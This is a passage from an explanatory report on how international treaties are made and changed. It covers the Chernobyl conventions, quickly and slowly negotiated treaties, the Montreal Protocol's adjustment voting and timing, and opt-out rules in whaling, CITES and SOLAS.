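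Oleh Korikov, the head of Ukraine's nuclear regulator, said that Russia had blocked the plant's automated radiation monitoring system, which left Ukraine virtually unable to carry out the convention itself, according to UNN's *SNRIU Chairman*. He said IAEA experts stationed at the plant were collecting radiation data more or less by hand. The plant is still in danger. On 16 April 2026 it lost all outside power for more than two hours and depended on diesel generators for cooling, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Ukraine*.

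Russia and Ukraine also could not easily force a ruling on their obligations. Novotná and Handrlica expect disputes over who would direct foreign assistance in occupied territory, and point to the settlement procedure in the Assistance Convention. But both states rejected compulsory arbitration and court proceedings when they ratified the two conventions, and the Treaty Database still lists those declarations.

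### What the IAEA built on the conventions

The thin text can be viewed more favourably, as a base for the IAEA to build on. Before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the IAEA played only a minor part in coordinating emergency planning. To carry out its functions under the Notification Convention, it set up an emergency centre, which formally began operating in 1989. That year it also issued an operations manual that explains to governments how to send and verify messages. By 1996 it could quickly reach 245 national contact points through the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications system.

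Since then the IAEA has kept adding to the system without changing the treaty. From 2000 a second manual organised a network of national experts and equipment that states could call on. In 2001 officials from the national contact points began meeting every two years. The centre now takes messages around the clock and responds to emergencies whatever their cause, including deliberate acts. The IAEA's lawyers explain in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume that practical arrangements developed to deal with events that had fallen outside the strict scope of the conventions.

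In May 2005 the IAEA also ran a two-day exercise simulating an emergency at the Cernavoda plant in Romania, to find weaknesses in how countries exchange information. Mexico, Morocco, Hungary and the United Arab Emirates hosted later exercises in the series between 2008 and 2021, according to PreventionWeb's *Strengthening global nuclear emergency preparedness*.

The response to Fukushima is the best evidence that this system works. Within four hours of the earthquake, the IAEA had contacted Japan, informed other governments and asked weather centres to model where a release might go. It later received radiation measurements from 37 countries other than Japan. It did not first have to settle whether the accident met the conditions for mandatory notification, because its emergency arrangements apply whether or not anyone invokes the conventions.

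The IAEA might have built a similar centre without a treaty, on the guidelines of 1984 and 1985, and it has helped states that never signed. But the conventions give the IAEA defined tasks in an emergency and oblige each party to name a contact point, which probably made it easier to persuade governments to take part and keep paying for the system. A longer text with a wider duty would have been a worse base if the United States or the Soviet Union had stayed out.

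The operational system makes up for the vague text when the state that had the accident is willing to talk, as Japan was, but it helps much less when the state is unwilling. In 2017 the IAEA had the centre, the manual and a network of contacts, and could assemble measurements from across Europe, but it could not establish where the ruthenium came from.

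## When does a crisis produce a treaty quickly?

Few crises produce a treaty as quickly as Chernobyl, which led to one within five months. Nearly seven years after the first outbreak of Covid-19, governments still can't sign the agreement they negotiated in response. The table compares some fast and slow cases, timed from the decision to negotiate or, for landmines, from a minister's public challenge to do so.

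| Case | From mandate to text | From text to entry into force | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 10 days of final talks | 11 weeks | Eight years of failed talks and a similar proposal from 1961 |
| Chernobyl conventions, 1986 | 4 months | 1 month and 5 months | IAEA guidelines from 1984 and 1985 |
| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | 11 months | 17 months | A 1996 protocol restricting mines |
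| Syria joins the Chemical Weapons Convention, 2013 | No new text | 30 days after joining | The whole treaty, from 1992 |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | 2 years 9 months | 2 years 4 months | Voluntary IAEA safety standards |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | 3 years 5 months | Not yet open for signature | The International Health Regulations |

### The fast cases

The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed on the text in Moscow in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. But governments had been discussing a test ban since 1955. Kimball and Boese write in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that the talks kept failing over inspections, which the Americans wanted to catch secret tests and the Soviets regarded as a cover for spying. In September 1961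 the American and British leaders proposed banning only atmospheric tests, which could be detected without inspections, but the Soviets rejected the idea.

On 2 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that he would accept a ban limited to the atmosphere, space and water. When the talks opened on 15 July he withdrew an earlier offer of two or three inspections, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. The American and British envoys saw no point in arguing and settled for the partial ban. Three days later the American envoy, Averell Harriman, reported his theory that Khrushchev wanted a treaty at that moment because he hoped to get as many countries as possible to join and so isolate China, his rival for the leadership of world communism. The treaty needed only three ratifications to take effect, as its text in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* shows,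 although one of them required the US Senate's approval.

No single disaster prompted the Mine Ban Convention. In May 1996 a consensus-based review conference on an older weapons convention ended without a ban on anti-personnel mines, although more than 40 states supported one. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged governments to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a ban. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) says that Austria circulated a draft within weeks, borrowing from the 1996 talks and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Maslen and Herby attended the final negotiations for the International Committee of the Red Cross. Governments adopted the treaty in Oslo in September 1997 and began signing it in December. The 14 months usually cited for the treaty run from Axworthy's challenge to the signing.

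The organisers had also changed the rules so that only states that had endorsed a declaration in favour of a total ban could vote in Oslo, and two thirds of them could decide a question if consensus failed. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, but the others refused, and it withdrew shortly before the end. According to the Acronym Institute, the withdrawal led to no substantive change in the draft.

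Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks of the August 2013 chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. A coalition led by the United States and France had threatened air strikes, according to InDepthNews' *Syria Starts Abandoning Chemical Weapons*. On 12 September Syria told the UN that it intended to apply the convention provisionally, and on 14 September it deposited its document of accession, according to the *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2013) of the OPCW, which oversees the convention. The United States and Russia agreed on a framework for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons the same day (United Nations, 2013).

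The convention entered into force for Syria on 14 October, so provisional application covered about a month. Syria could not decide this alone. The OPCW (2013) forwarded its request to the existing parties, and under the International Law Commission's guidelines, one state's declaration can be the basis for provisional application if the other states accept it. The case is good evidence of how fast a state can join a treaty under threat of attack, but little evidence of how fast states can write one, because the text was already 21 years old.

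### Two accidents without a new treaty

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 released very little radiation. *The Option Space*, an online publication about AI and geopolitics, says other governments mainly sent observers, read the American reports and reviewed their own rules. The IAEA set up teams to review safety at nuclear plants, but only at the host country's request. *The Option Space* concludes that the accident revealed no gap in international law, but the three governments that asked for a convention afterwards evidently thought there was one. Their request led to the guidelines behind the 1986 Chernobyl conventions, so Three Mile Island may be better understood as the slow first stage of those conventions than as a crisis that produced nothing.

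Fukushima had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but it led only to a non-binding action plan and later a declaration. One likely reason is that treaties on notification, assistance and plant safety existed by 2011, so the gaps in the law were less obvious than in 1986. Most of the fallout also landed in Japan or the Pacific, which gave other governments less reason to demand new obligations.

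### The Pandemic Agreement

In December 2021, nearly two years into the COVID-19 pandemic, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a body to negotiate a pandemic treaty. After 13 formal rounds and many informal meetings, it finished a text on 16 April 2025, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, adopted the agreement by consensus on 20 May, as WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) reports. The US health secretary told the Assembly that his country would not participate, according to UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025), and the United States left the WHO in January 2026.

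The negotiators left one part for later, an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Under it, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts this annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications. The Assembly had planned to consider the annex in May 2026 but extended the talks instead (WHO, *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly*, 2026). After another two weeks of meetings in November 2026, the negotiators had still not finished and were aiming for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

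The dispute is largely about what countries get for sharing samples and data. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that African states want these to remain with countries or regions. A manufacturer would have to accept a data access agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using them. One counterargument is that companies can get the genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan, speaking for its region, answered that countries will share quickly only if they can trace what happens to their material and see what they get in return. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* attributes part of the difficulty to the main agreement, which contains no firm duties to share intellectual property, technology and know-how, so those arguments have come back in the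 talks on the annex.

The urgency has also faded. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that in September 2026 one of the agreement's architects warned against delay. But some delegations at that month's talks told Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, that delegations had agreed there was no reason to rush, given the stakes.

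The negotiators of 1986 also set aside their hardest question, nuclear weapons, but the Notification Convention could work without an answer. The pandemic negotiators postponed a question too, but they delayed the rest of the agreement until it was settled, because countries that want a share of the vaccines would have much less leverage once the rest was in force. As a result, five years after the talks began, the agreement binds no country.

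### Which conditions seem to matter?

*The Option Space* compared several of these crises to assess whether an AI accident would lead to a treaty. It proposes five conditions that make an agreement more likely: an existing institution that can convene states and draft a text, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests and a ready solution. The next table applies four of them. Some entries are judgement calls, especially in the last column, which records whether a text or a close model for one already existed.

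| Case | Used an existing institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Ready text or model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mine Ban Convention | No | Yes | Mostly not | Yes |
| Syria | Yes | Disputed | Mostly not | Yes |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | Partly |
| Covid-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No |

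Only the last column separates the fast cases from the slow ones. An existing institution clearly helped after Chernobyl. *The Option Space* argues plausibly that without the IAEA, Western and Soviet governments would have struggled to agree on who should host the talks. But supporters of the mine ban got their treaty by leaving the existing forum, and the WHO could not speed up the pandemic talks, even though it has far more experience of epidemics than the IAEA had of drafting emergency treaties.

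*The Option Space* also suggests that disputes over the origin of Covid-19 hindered cooperation. They probably worsened relations between the United States and China, but the annex is stalled over who gets vaccines and on what terms, and those questions would be just as hard if everybody agreed on where the virus came from. Syria's government joined the convention despite a similar dispute over the Ghouta attack, which it blamed on rebels.

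A ready solution isn't enough either. Moscow turned down a partial test ban in 1961 but accepted much the same deal less than two years later, so the difference must lie in what the governments wanted. Aligned interests therefore look like the most important condition, but they are also the hardest to test for, because it is easy to infer them afterwards from whether the talks succeeded. Evidence from the time, such as Harriman's telegram about China, is therefore worth more than later explanations. The mine ban's organisers negotiated mainly with states that already agreed, rather than waiting for interests to align.

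These conclusions rest on a few hand-picked cases. *The Option Space* chose examples that were well documented, often came up in discussions of AI and varied in how much cooperation followed. It describes its conditions as a rough map and acknowledges that they overlap. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts and examined ten arms control treaties. He found that most had been in preparation for years or decades before a political opening came. But he selected the treaties partly for their ratifications, compliance and reduction of harm, so the sample favours successes and can't show how many equally well-prepared drafts failed. Some certainly did, including the emergency assistance treaty that the IAEA gave up on in the 1960s and the comprehensive test ban that negotiators abandoned in July 1963. A few cases can show that a treaty is possible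 without a given condition, as the mine ban was without an existing institution, but not how much each condition improves the odds.

### Are quick treaties quick because they require little?

The test ban required fairly little of the nuclear powers. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but they could keep developing weapons by testing underground, and they did so for about three more decades. President Kennedy had won his generals' support by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests. The Chernobyl conventions also required little of most governments, since they mainly oblige a state to pass on information after a rare event and let it refuse requests for help.

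The Mine Ban Convention is the best counterexample, because governments agreed on its demanding duties in less than a year. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines and allows no reservations. Each party must destroy its stockpiles within four years and clear its mined land within ten, though it can ask for more time to clear. Governments saved time instead by keeping verification light, relying mainly on reports by the parties and possible fact-finding missions. They also saved time because states that found a total ban too burdensome could stay out, as the treaty did not need their consent.

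Such a ban may not last when its members feel threatened. By June 2025 the UN Secretary-General had expressed concern about withdrawals, and Ukraine was also moving to leave, according to headlines collected in Better World Info's *Mine Ban Treaty*. Under the convention, however, a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends.

Slow negotiation doesn't guarantee strict duties. The Convention on Nuclear Safety took about eight times as long as the Chernobyl conventions to go from mandate to text in the same organisation, yet it relies mainly on peer review. Its subject was more sensitive because it concerned how governments regulate their own industry all year round. The IAEA's lawyers, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, note that aircraft and ships had long been under binding international safety rules, whereas a power plant stays within one country's jurisdiction.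 The extra time probably went into getting governments to accept any binding rules on that subject.

A quick, limited treaty can also make a stricter one harder to get. The test ban's parties declared in its text that they were seeking a treaty to end all nuclear tests, including those underground. But Kimball and Boese argue that ending the most visible tests reduced the public pressure for a comprehensive ban. Negotiators did not complete one until 1996, 33 years later.

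## How does the Montreal Protocol bind all its parties to tighter limits?

The Montreal Protocol also began as a limited treaty, but its drafters gave the parties a quick way to tighten it. The treaty protects the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed that industrialised countries would halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. The parties later required those countries to end their consumption by 1996, except for uses that the parties agreed were essential. They made this change by adjustment under Article 2(9) of the Protocol, which does not require ratification.

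### The steps in Article 2(9)

The Protocol limits how much of each group of chemicals a party may produce and consume, where consumption means production plus imports minus exports. Each chemical has a weight that reflects how much ozone it destroys. For example, a country that consumed 100 tonnes of CFC-11 (weight 1.0) and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 (weight 0.8) in 1986 has a baseline of 140 weighted tonnes. A 50 per cent limit allows it to consume 70 weighted tonnes, in any mix of chemicals from the group. The parties can change the weights and the size and timing of the limits by adjustment.

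The current text, in the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), sets out these steps:

1. Expert panels report on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics. The parties must use such reports to assess the limits at least every four years, and must base any adjustment on these assessments.
2. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
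3. At the meeting, the parties make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If those efforts fail, the parties can vote "as a last resort". A proposal needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of the Article 5 parties voting and a majority of the other parties voting.
5. The depositary, the UN Secretary-General, notifies all parties of the decision.
6. Six months after that notice, the adjustment binds every party, unless the decision sets a different date.

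The adjustment also binds parties that voted against it or were absent. They can't opt out by objecting, as they could under tacit acceptance, and the Protocol allows no reservations.

### Which coalitions could pass an adjustment?

The original 1987 voting rule required a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, according to the text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003). Because the rule counted the consumption of all parties, not just those voting, countries that together consumed more than half could block an adjustment by not voting for it, however many smaller consumers supported it.

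The original text also made it harder to loosen the main limit than to tighten it. To cancel the 50 per cent cut in CFCs planned for 1998, the parties would have needed two thirds of the votes, cast by parties that together accounted for two thirds of consumption.

The London Amendment of 1990 replaced the consumption condition with the two separate majorities, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990) shows. If 105 Article 5 parties and 45 other parties vote, a proposal needs at least 100 of the 150 votes, including at least 53 from Article 5 parties and at least 23 from the others.

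| Article 5 parties in favour | Others in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0 | 105 | Fails, with no support among the others |
| 105 | 22 | 127 | Fails, one vote short of a majority of the others |
| 77 | 23 | 100 | Passes |
| 55 | 45 | 100 | Passes |
| 53 | 45 | 98 | Fails, two votes short of two thirds |

In this example, the requirement for a separate majority of Article 5 parties makes no difference. The other parties have only 45 votes, so any proposal that reaches 100 must have the support of at least 55 Article 5 parties. The requirement only matters when Article 5 parties have no more than twice as many votes as the others. With 60 Article 5 parties and 90 others, for example, it would stop the others from passing a proposal with the support of only ten Article 5 parties.

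The requirement for a majority among the other parties matters much more. In the example, 23 of them can block a proposal that the remaining 127 voters support. The European Union may cast one vote for each member state that is a party, so its 27 votes would be enough to block the proposal. The London Amendment removed the big consumers' veto, but industrialised countries as a group kept a strong one.

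Abstentions don't count as votes under the rules of procedure, so a party that abstains makes it easier to reach a two-thirds majority. Two thirds of all parties must be present for the meeting to decide anything.

For a while it was also unclear which voting rule applied. The London Amendment bound only the parties that ratified it, and just 65 had done so by the end of July 1993, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). That handbook prints the old and new conditions side by side. If the parties had voted on the adjustments they made in Copenhagen in November 1992, the losing side could have argued that the vote followed the wrong rule.

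### How long does an adjustment take?

The parties adopted one set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995. The Secretary-General's notice of them, reproduced in *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), is dated 5 February 1996, and most took effect on 5 August, eight months after adoption. Proposals also had to reach the parties six months before the meeting, so the shortest possible time from proposal to binding limit was about 14 months.

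Two of those months passed before the depositary sent the notice. If he had sent it on the day of adoption, the minimum would have been a year. The parties can also choose another date for an adjustment to take effect, and in 1995 they postponed the one on methyl bromide, a pesticide, until January 1997. The wording presumably lets them choose an earlier date too, but they would still have to circulate the proposal for six months and base it on a suitable assessment. The panels have up to a year to report, so a problem they had not yet studied could take much longer.

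An adjustment can also take effect years before it requires any cuts. The first new reduction in methyl bromide under the 1995 adjustments was due in 2001. The procedure therefore quickly settles what the law will require, which gives companies time to find substitutes, but nobody has shown that it can force sudden cuts.

### What needs an amendment instead?

An adjustment can't add a chemical to the Protocol. The parties need an amendment, which follows the procedure in the Protocol's parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, and as usual binds only the parties that ratify it.

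At four meetings the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment. These meetings allow an unusually good comparison of the two because the governments, the subject and the timing were the same. The dates come from the Ozone Secretariat's 2003 handbook.

| Meeting | Adjustments bound all parties | Amendment bound the first parties to ratify it |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 | August 1992 |
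| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 | June 1994 |
| Montreal, September 1997 | June 1998 | November 1999 |
| Beijing, December 1999 | July 2000 | February 2002 |

The amendments took effect between 9 and 19 months after the adjustments. The difference in coverage was much larger, since it took until 2014, 24 years after the London meeting, for all 197 parties to ratify the four amendments, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline*. Part of that delay came from states that joined the Protocol itself late, but a state that joins late must accept all earlier adjustments at once.

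The Kigali Amendment shows why the parties still need the slower route. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Protocol did not control them, so the parties could not limit them by adjustment. Governments held discussions for six years before they agreed in 2015 to work towards an amendment. They adopted it in October 2016, it entered into force in January 2019, and the number of ratifications passed 100 in 2020. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

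Now that the Protocol covers HFCs, the parties can adjust the limits on them as well. Article 2(9) makes adjustments binding on all parties, but a state that has not ratified the Kigali Amendment has no HFC limit to adjust, so an adjustment would presumably have no effect on that state until it ratified.

### What have the parties adjusted?

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings. The next table gives the main changes. Percentages are shares of a party's baseline, and "zero" still allows some exempted uses. Dates apply to industrialised countries unless the table mentions developing countries.

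| Meeting | Main changes |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Main CFCs: zero from 2000, instead of 50 per cent from 1998. Halons, used in fire extinguishers: zero from 2000, instead of a freeze |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Main CFCs: zero from 1996. Halons: zero from 1994. Other CFCs and carbon tetrachloride: zero from 1996, instead of 2000. Methyl chloroform, a solvent: zero from 1996, instead of 2005 |
| Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide: zero from 2010, instead of a freeze. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), milder substitutes for CFCs: a slightly lower ceiling, and zero from 2040 in developing countries |
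| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide: zero from 2005, and from 2015 in developing countries |
| Beijing, 1999 | Extra production to supply developing countries: zero from 2010 for CFCs and halons, and from 2015 for methyl bromide |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs: 25 per cent from 2010, instead of 35 per cent. In developing countries, zero from 2030, instead of 2040 |
| Quito, 2018 | HCFCs: more permitted uses for the small amount still allowed after 2020 |

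The first round of adjustments made the biggest change. A government that ratified the Protocol in 1988 had promised to halve its consumption of CFCs. Under the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), it had to reach zero by 2000, and in 1992 the parties moved that date to 1996. This is a strong form of advance consent, since the government had ratified only the first of these three obligations. It did have notice, though, because the 1987 preamble already gave the elimination of these chemicals as the ultimate objective.

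The parties can also use the procedure to loosen limits, as they did in the Quito round. An older version of the text, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), allowed industrialised countries a last 0.5 per cent of their HCFC baseline in the 2020s, only for servicing refrigerators and air conditioners. The parties have since extended that allowance, without raising it, to fire protection equipment, the manufacture of rocket engines and certain aerosols for treating burns. Such small corrections would hardly justify a new round of ratification in nearly 200 countries.

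The parties appear to have adopted all seven rounds by consensus, as states usually do even where they may vote. The depositary's notices for 1995 and 1997, the latter in *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997), record the adoption of the adjustments but no vote. The speed in the earlier comparison therefore came from doing without ratification. The option of a majority vote may still have helped indirectly, because a government holding out alone knew that the others could outvote it.

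### Why did governments accept this power?

Governments accepted this power partly because it is narrow. A government that joined knew which chemicals the parties could restrict and could work out which of its industries used them. The parties can't use an adjustment to add a chemical, create an institution or demand money. They appoint the expert panels and set the panels' terms of reference, so no outside body decides when the limits should change. Adjustments must be based on an assessment, which gives some protection against arbitrary decisions, although the Protocol doesn't define how closely the parties must follow the experts. The exemptions for essential uses probably also helped, because a government could accept an early deadline without knowing whether substitutes would be ready for every product.

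An adjustment can bind every party without setting the same limit for all of them. Developing countries qualify as Article 5 parties if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the original CFCs and halons. At first, these countries could comply ten years later than the others. In 1995 the parties set their deadlines ten years behind the 1990 schedule, not the faster 1992 one, so they had until 2010 rather than 2006 to phase out CFCs.

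Industrialised countries also pay Article 5 parties' agreed extra costs of compliance through the Multilateral Fund, which the London Amendment created. In November 2026 the parties agreed on US$695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money, the Ozone Secretariat reported. An Article 5 party can give notice that inadequate support has left it unable to comply. The other parties must then consider the matter at their next meeting, and until then nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that party. Industrialised countries that want the limits to hold therefore have a reason to keep paying.

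The Fund can't explain why the first governments accepted the power, however, because it wasn't in the 1987 text that set up the adjustment procedure. That text promised developing countries little more than technical assistance and help with access to finance. The industrialised countries that dominated consumption could then veto adjustments. They gave up that veto in the same amendment that created the Fund, which looks like a bargain with the developing countries, though the amendment's text doesn't give the reasons.

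Trade rules discouraged states from staying out. Parties must ban trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside the Protocol. A state that has joined the Protocol but has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical, so the bans also put pressure on states to ratify amendments. A state outside the treaty can avoid the bans if the parties find that it fully complies with the limits and has reported its data, but it then has the same duties as a party without a vote on changing them. Some governments may therefore have accepted the adjustment procedure mainly because staying outside the Protocol would have been worse.

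A party that won't accept an adjustment may give notice of withdrawal from the Protocol once four years have passed since it took on the first CFC limit. Withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, which can be too late to avoid being bound. A state that gave notice on the day the parties adopted the 1995 adjustments would have remained a party until December 1996, four months after most of the adjustments took effect, though it would have left long before the first new cut in methyl bromide. The right to withdraw is therefore useful as long as the parties don't order cuts at very short notice. But a party must leave the whole treaty to escape one adjustment, and would then face the trade bans.

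### Is the ozone layer recovering, and how much is due to adjustments?

By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That year's Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometres during its peak weeks. The Ozone Secretariat reports that scientists attribute its size mainly to an unusually strong and persistent polar vortex, a ring of cold winds around Antarctica. Ozone concentrations inside the hole were higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s, which suggests that the recovery is on track. A single large hole is weak evidence against recovery because the weather varies so much from year to year. The 2014 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its pre-1980 state by mid-century.

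The latest full assessment is from 2022, and the next is due at the end of 2026, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The 2022 assessment found larger than expected emissions of HFCs, HCFCs and some CFCs that factories use as feedstock, or raw material for other chemicals. The parties would probably need an amendment to limit feedstock, because the Protocol's definition of production excludes it. There is also an unexplained gap between countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, and the amounts scientists measure in the air. Tighter limits would not help much if the cause is unreported emissions. In November 2026 the parties responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis.

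Most of this evidence concerns the Protocol as a whole and can't isolate the effect of adjustments. Adjustments clearly mattered for the main CFCs and halons, because the 1987 text only required parties to halve CFCs and freeze halons. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so halving their production would have slowed the build-up without reversing it. For methyl bromide and HCFCs, the parties first had to pass an amendment, and adjustments then brought the final dates forward.

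However, governments that agreed to these cuts by consensus might have agreed to the same cuts as amendments. Judging by the four meetings that adopted both adjustments and amendments, the cuts would then have become binding between 9 and 19 months later for the first countries to ratify, and many years later for the slowest. Adjustments therefore probably contributed only part of the ozone layer's recovery, by binding countries sooner and covering more of them. How much ozone they saved depends on how much of the controlled substances the slower countries would have produced and consumed before ratifying. Some of them might have cut back anyway as substitutes became cheaper and the Fund paid for new equipment.

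## What other procedures change treaty duties without fresh ratification?

A party that disagrees with an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol has to comply or leave the treaty. Several other treaties also let governments change duties without fresh ratification by every party, but most give a dissenting state more freedom. The table lists the procedures in order, from the most freedom for such a state to the least.

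| What changes | Who decides | Majority | Can a state opt out? | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling limits | A commission of all parties | Three quarters of votes cast | Yes, by objecting | 3 months after notice, at least 6 if anyone objects |
| Lists of protected species under CITES | A conference of all parties | Two thirds of votes cast | Yes, by a reservation | 90 days after the conference |
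| Technical rules for ships under SOLAS | A committee open to all parties | Two thirds of votes cast, unless enough states then object | Yes, but its ships may have trouble in foreign ports | Usually 18 to 24 months |
| Lists of chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention | A council of 41 parties, then all parties if anyone objects | No objections, or two thirds of votes cast | No | About a year without objections, 20 months for Novichok agents |
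| Articles of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) | All members | Three fifths of members with 85 per cent of the votes | No, for most changes | 5 years for a 2010 reform |
| UN Charter | All members | Two thirds, including the five permanent members of the Security Council | No | 20 months for the first amendments |

### Objections and reservations: whaling and the wildlife trade

The whaling convention of 1946 keeps its catch limits in an annex, the Schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can amend. An amendment doesn't bind a party that objects within 90 days, unless the party later withdraws its objection. If one party objects, the others get at least another 90 days to decide whether to object too, presumably because no government wants to restrict its own whalers while a competitor's keep hunting. Objecting requires only a letter, and even a state with no whalers can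 do it. The Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* records an objection by the landlocked Czech Republic to amendments from 2014.

In July 1982 the Commission set the limits for all commercial whaling to zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. The vote was 25 to 7, just over the required three quarters. Many of the countries in favour, such as Egypt, Kenya and Oman, had no whaling industry. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*, and the moratorium took effect for all other members on 3 February 1983. Peru withdrew its objection that July. Japan did so in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States had threatened its fishing rights in American waters. Norway and Russia have never withdrawn their objections.

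Japan sought to protect its objection while it lasted. When the Commission copied the zero catch limits into its tables of individual whale stocks, Japan asked for a footnote stating that the limits did not bind governments with standing objections, as the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* shows. Without the footnote, someone might have argued that each new zero limit was a fresh amendment that Japan had failed to object to.

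Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Its whalers killed 418 minke whales in the 2026 season, about a quarter of the government's quota of 1,641, according to Ekolist.cz's *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026). The moratorium did not limit this catch. Since the catch fell far short of the quota, weak demand for whale meat is a more likely limit than the quota.

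Iceland voted against the moratorium but did not object in time, so it was bound. It left the convention in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that excluded the moratorium. Argentina, Mexico and the Netherlands protested, and Mexico announced that it would not regard Iceland as a party, according to the Dutch government's site Overheid.nl. Iceland resumed its hunt in June 2026, and the South China Morning Post's *Iceland resumes whale hunt amid protest* (2026) describes it as one of three countries that still openly permit whaling. Japan, another of the three, gave up its objection but kept hunting under the convention's exception for scientific research, then left the convention in 2019. The Animal Welfare Institute (2018), a campaign group, counted 38,539 whales killed by the three countries since 1986, including those Japan took for research.

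So all three of today's whaling countries found a legal way around the moratorium, but only Norway relied on the right to object. The moratorium did lead other countries that hunted whales in 1982, including Peru, to stop, but it had the least effect on the governments that most wanted to continue. Defenders of the opt-out can reply that without it Norway would have left the Commission, as Iceland and Japan did, and the Commission would have had even less influence over Norway.

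CITES, the 1973 convention on international trade in endangered species, works in a similar way. Its parties can add a species to the trade-restriction lists by two thirds of the votes cast, and the change takes effect 90 days after the meeting. Any party can enter a reservation during those 90 days, and the others then treat it as a non-party for trade in that species. A reservation is therefore most useful when the buyer has one too. Norway, Iceland and Japan all have reservations for minke whales, so they can trade the meat among themselves. An older report by the Animal Welfare Institute found that Norwegian whalers exported more than 230 tonnes of whale products in 15 years under Norway's reservation.

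### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted tacit acceptance because its older procedure had failed. SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, originally required two thirds of the parties to accept an amendment explicitly. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version in six different years between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force, according to IMO's *Conventions*. In 1974 governments adopted a new convention that incorporated those amendments.

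Governments had mostly supported these amendments, so the likely cause was that busy ministries never found accepting them urgent enough. The 1974 version deals with this by counting silence as acceptance. Suppose SOLAS has 150 parties, and 40 accept an amendment, 5 object and 105 don't answer. Under the old rule the amendment fails, because it needs 100 acceptances. Under the new rule it passes, because blocking it would take more than 50 objections, and it binds the 145 states that didn't object. The right to stay out is much older. According to the maritime law database i-law, the earlier rule already exempted governments that declared their refusal before an amendment entered into force.

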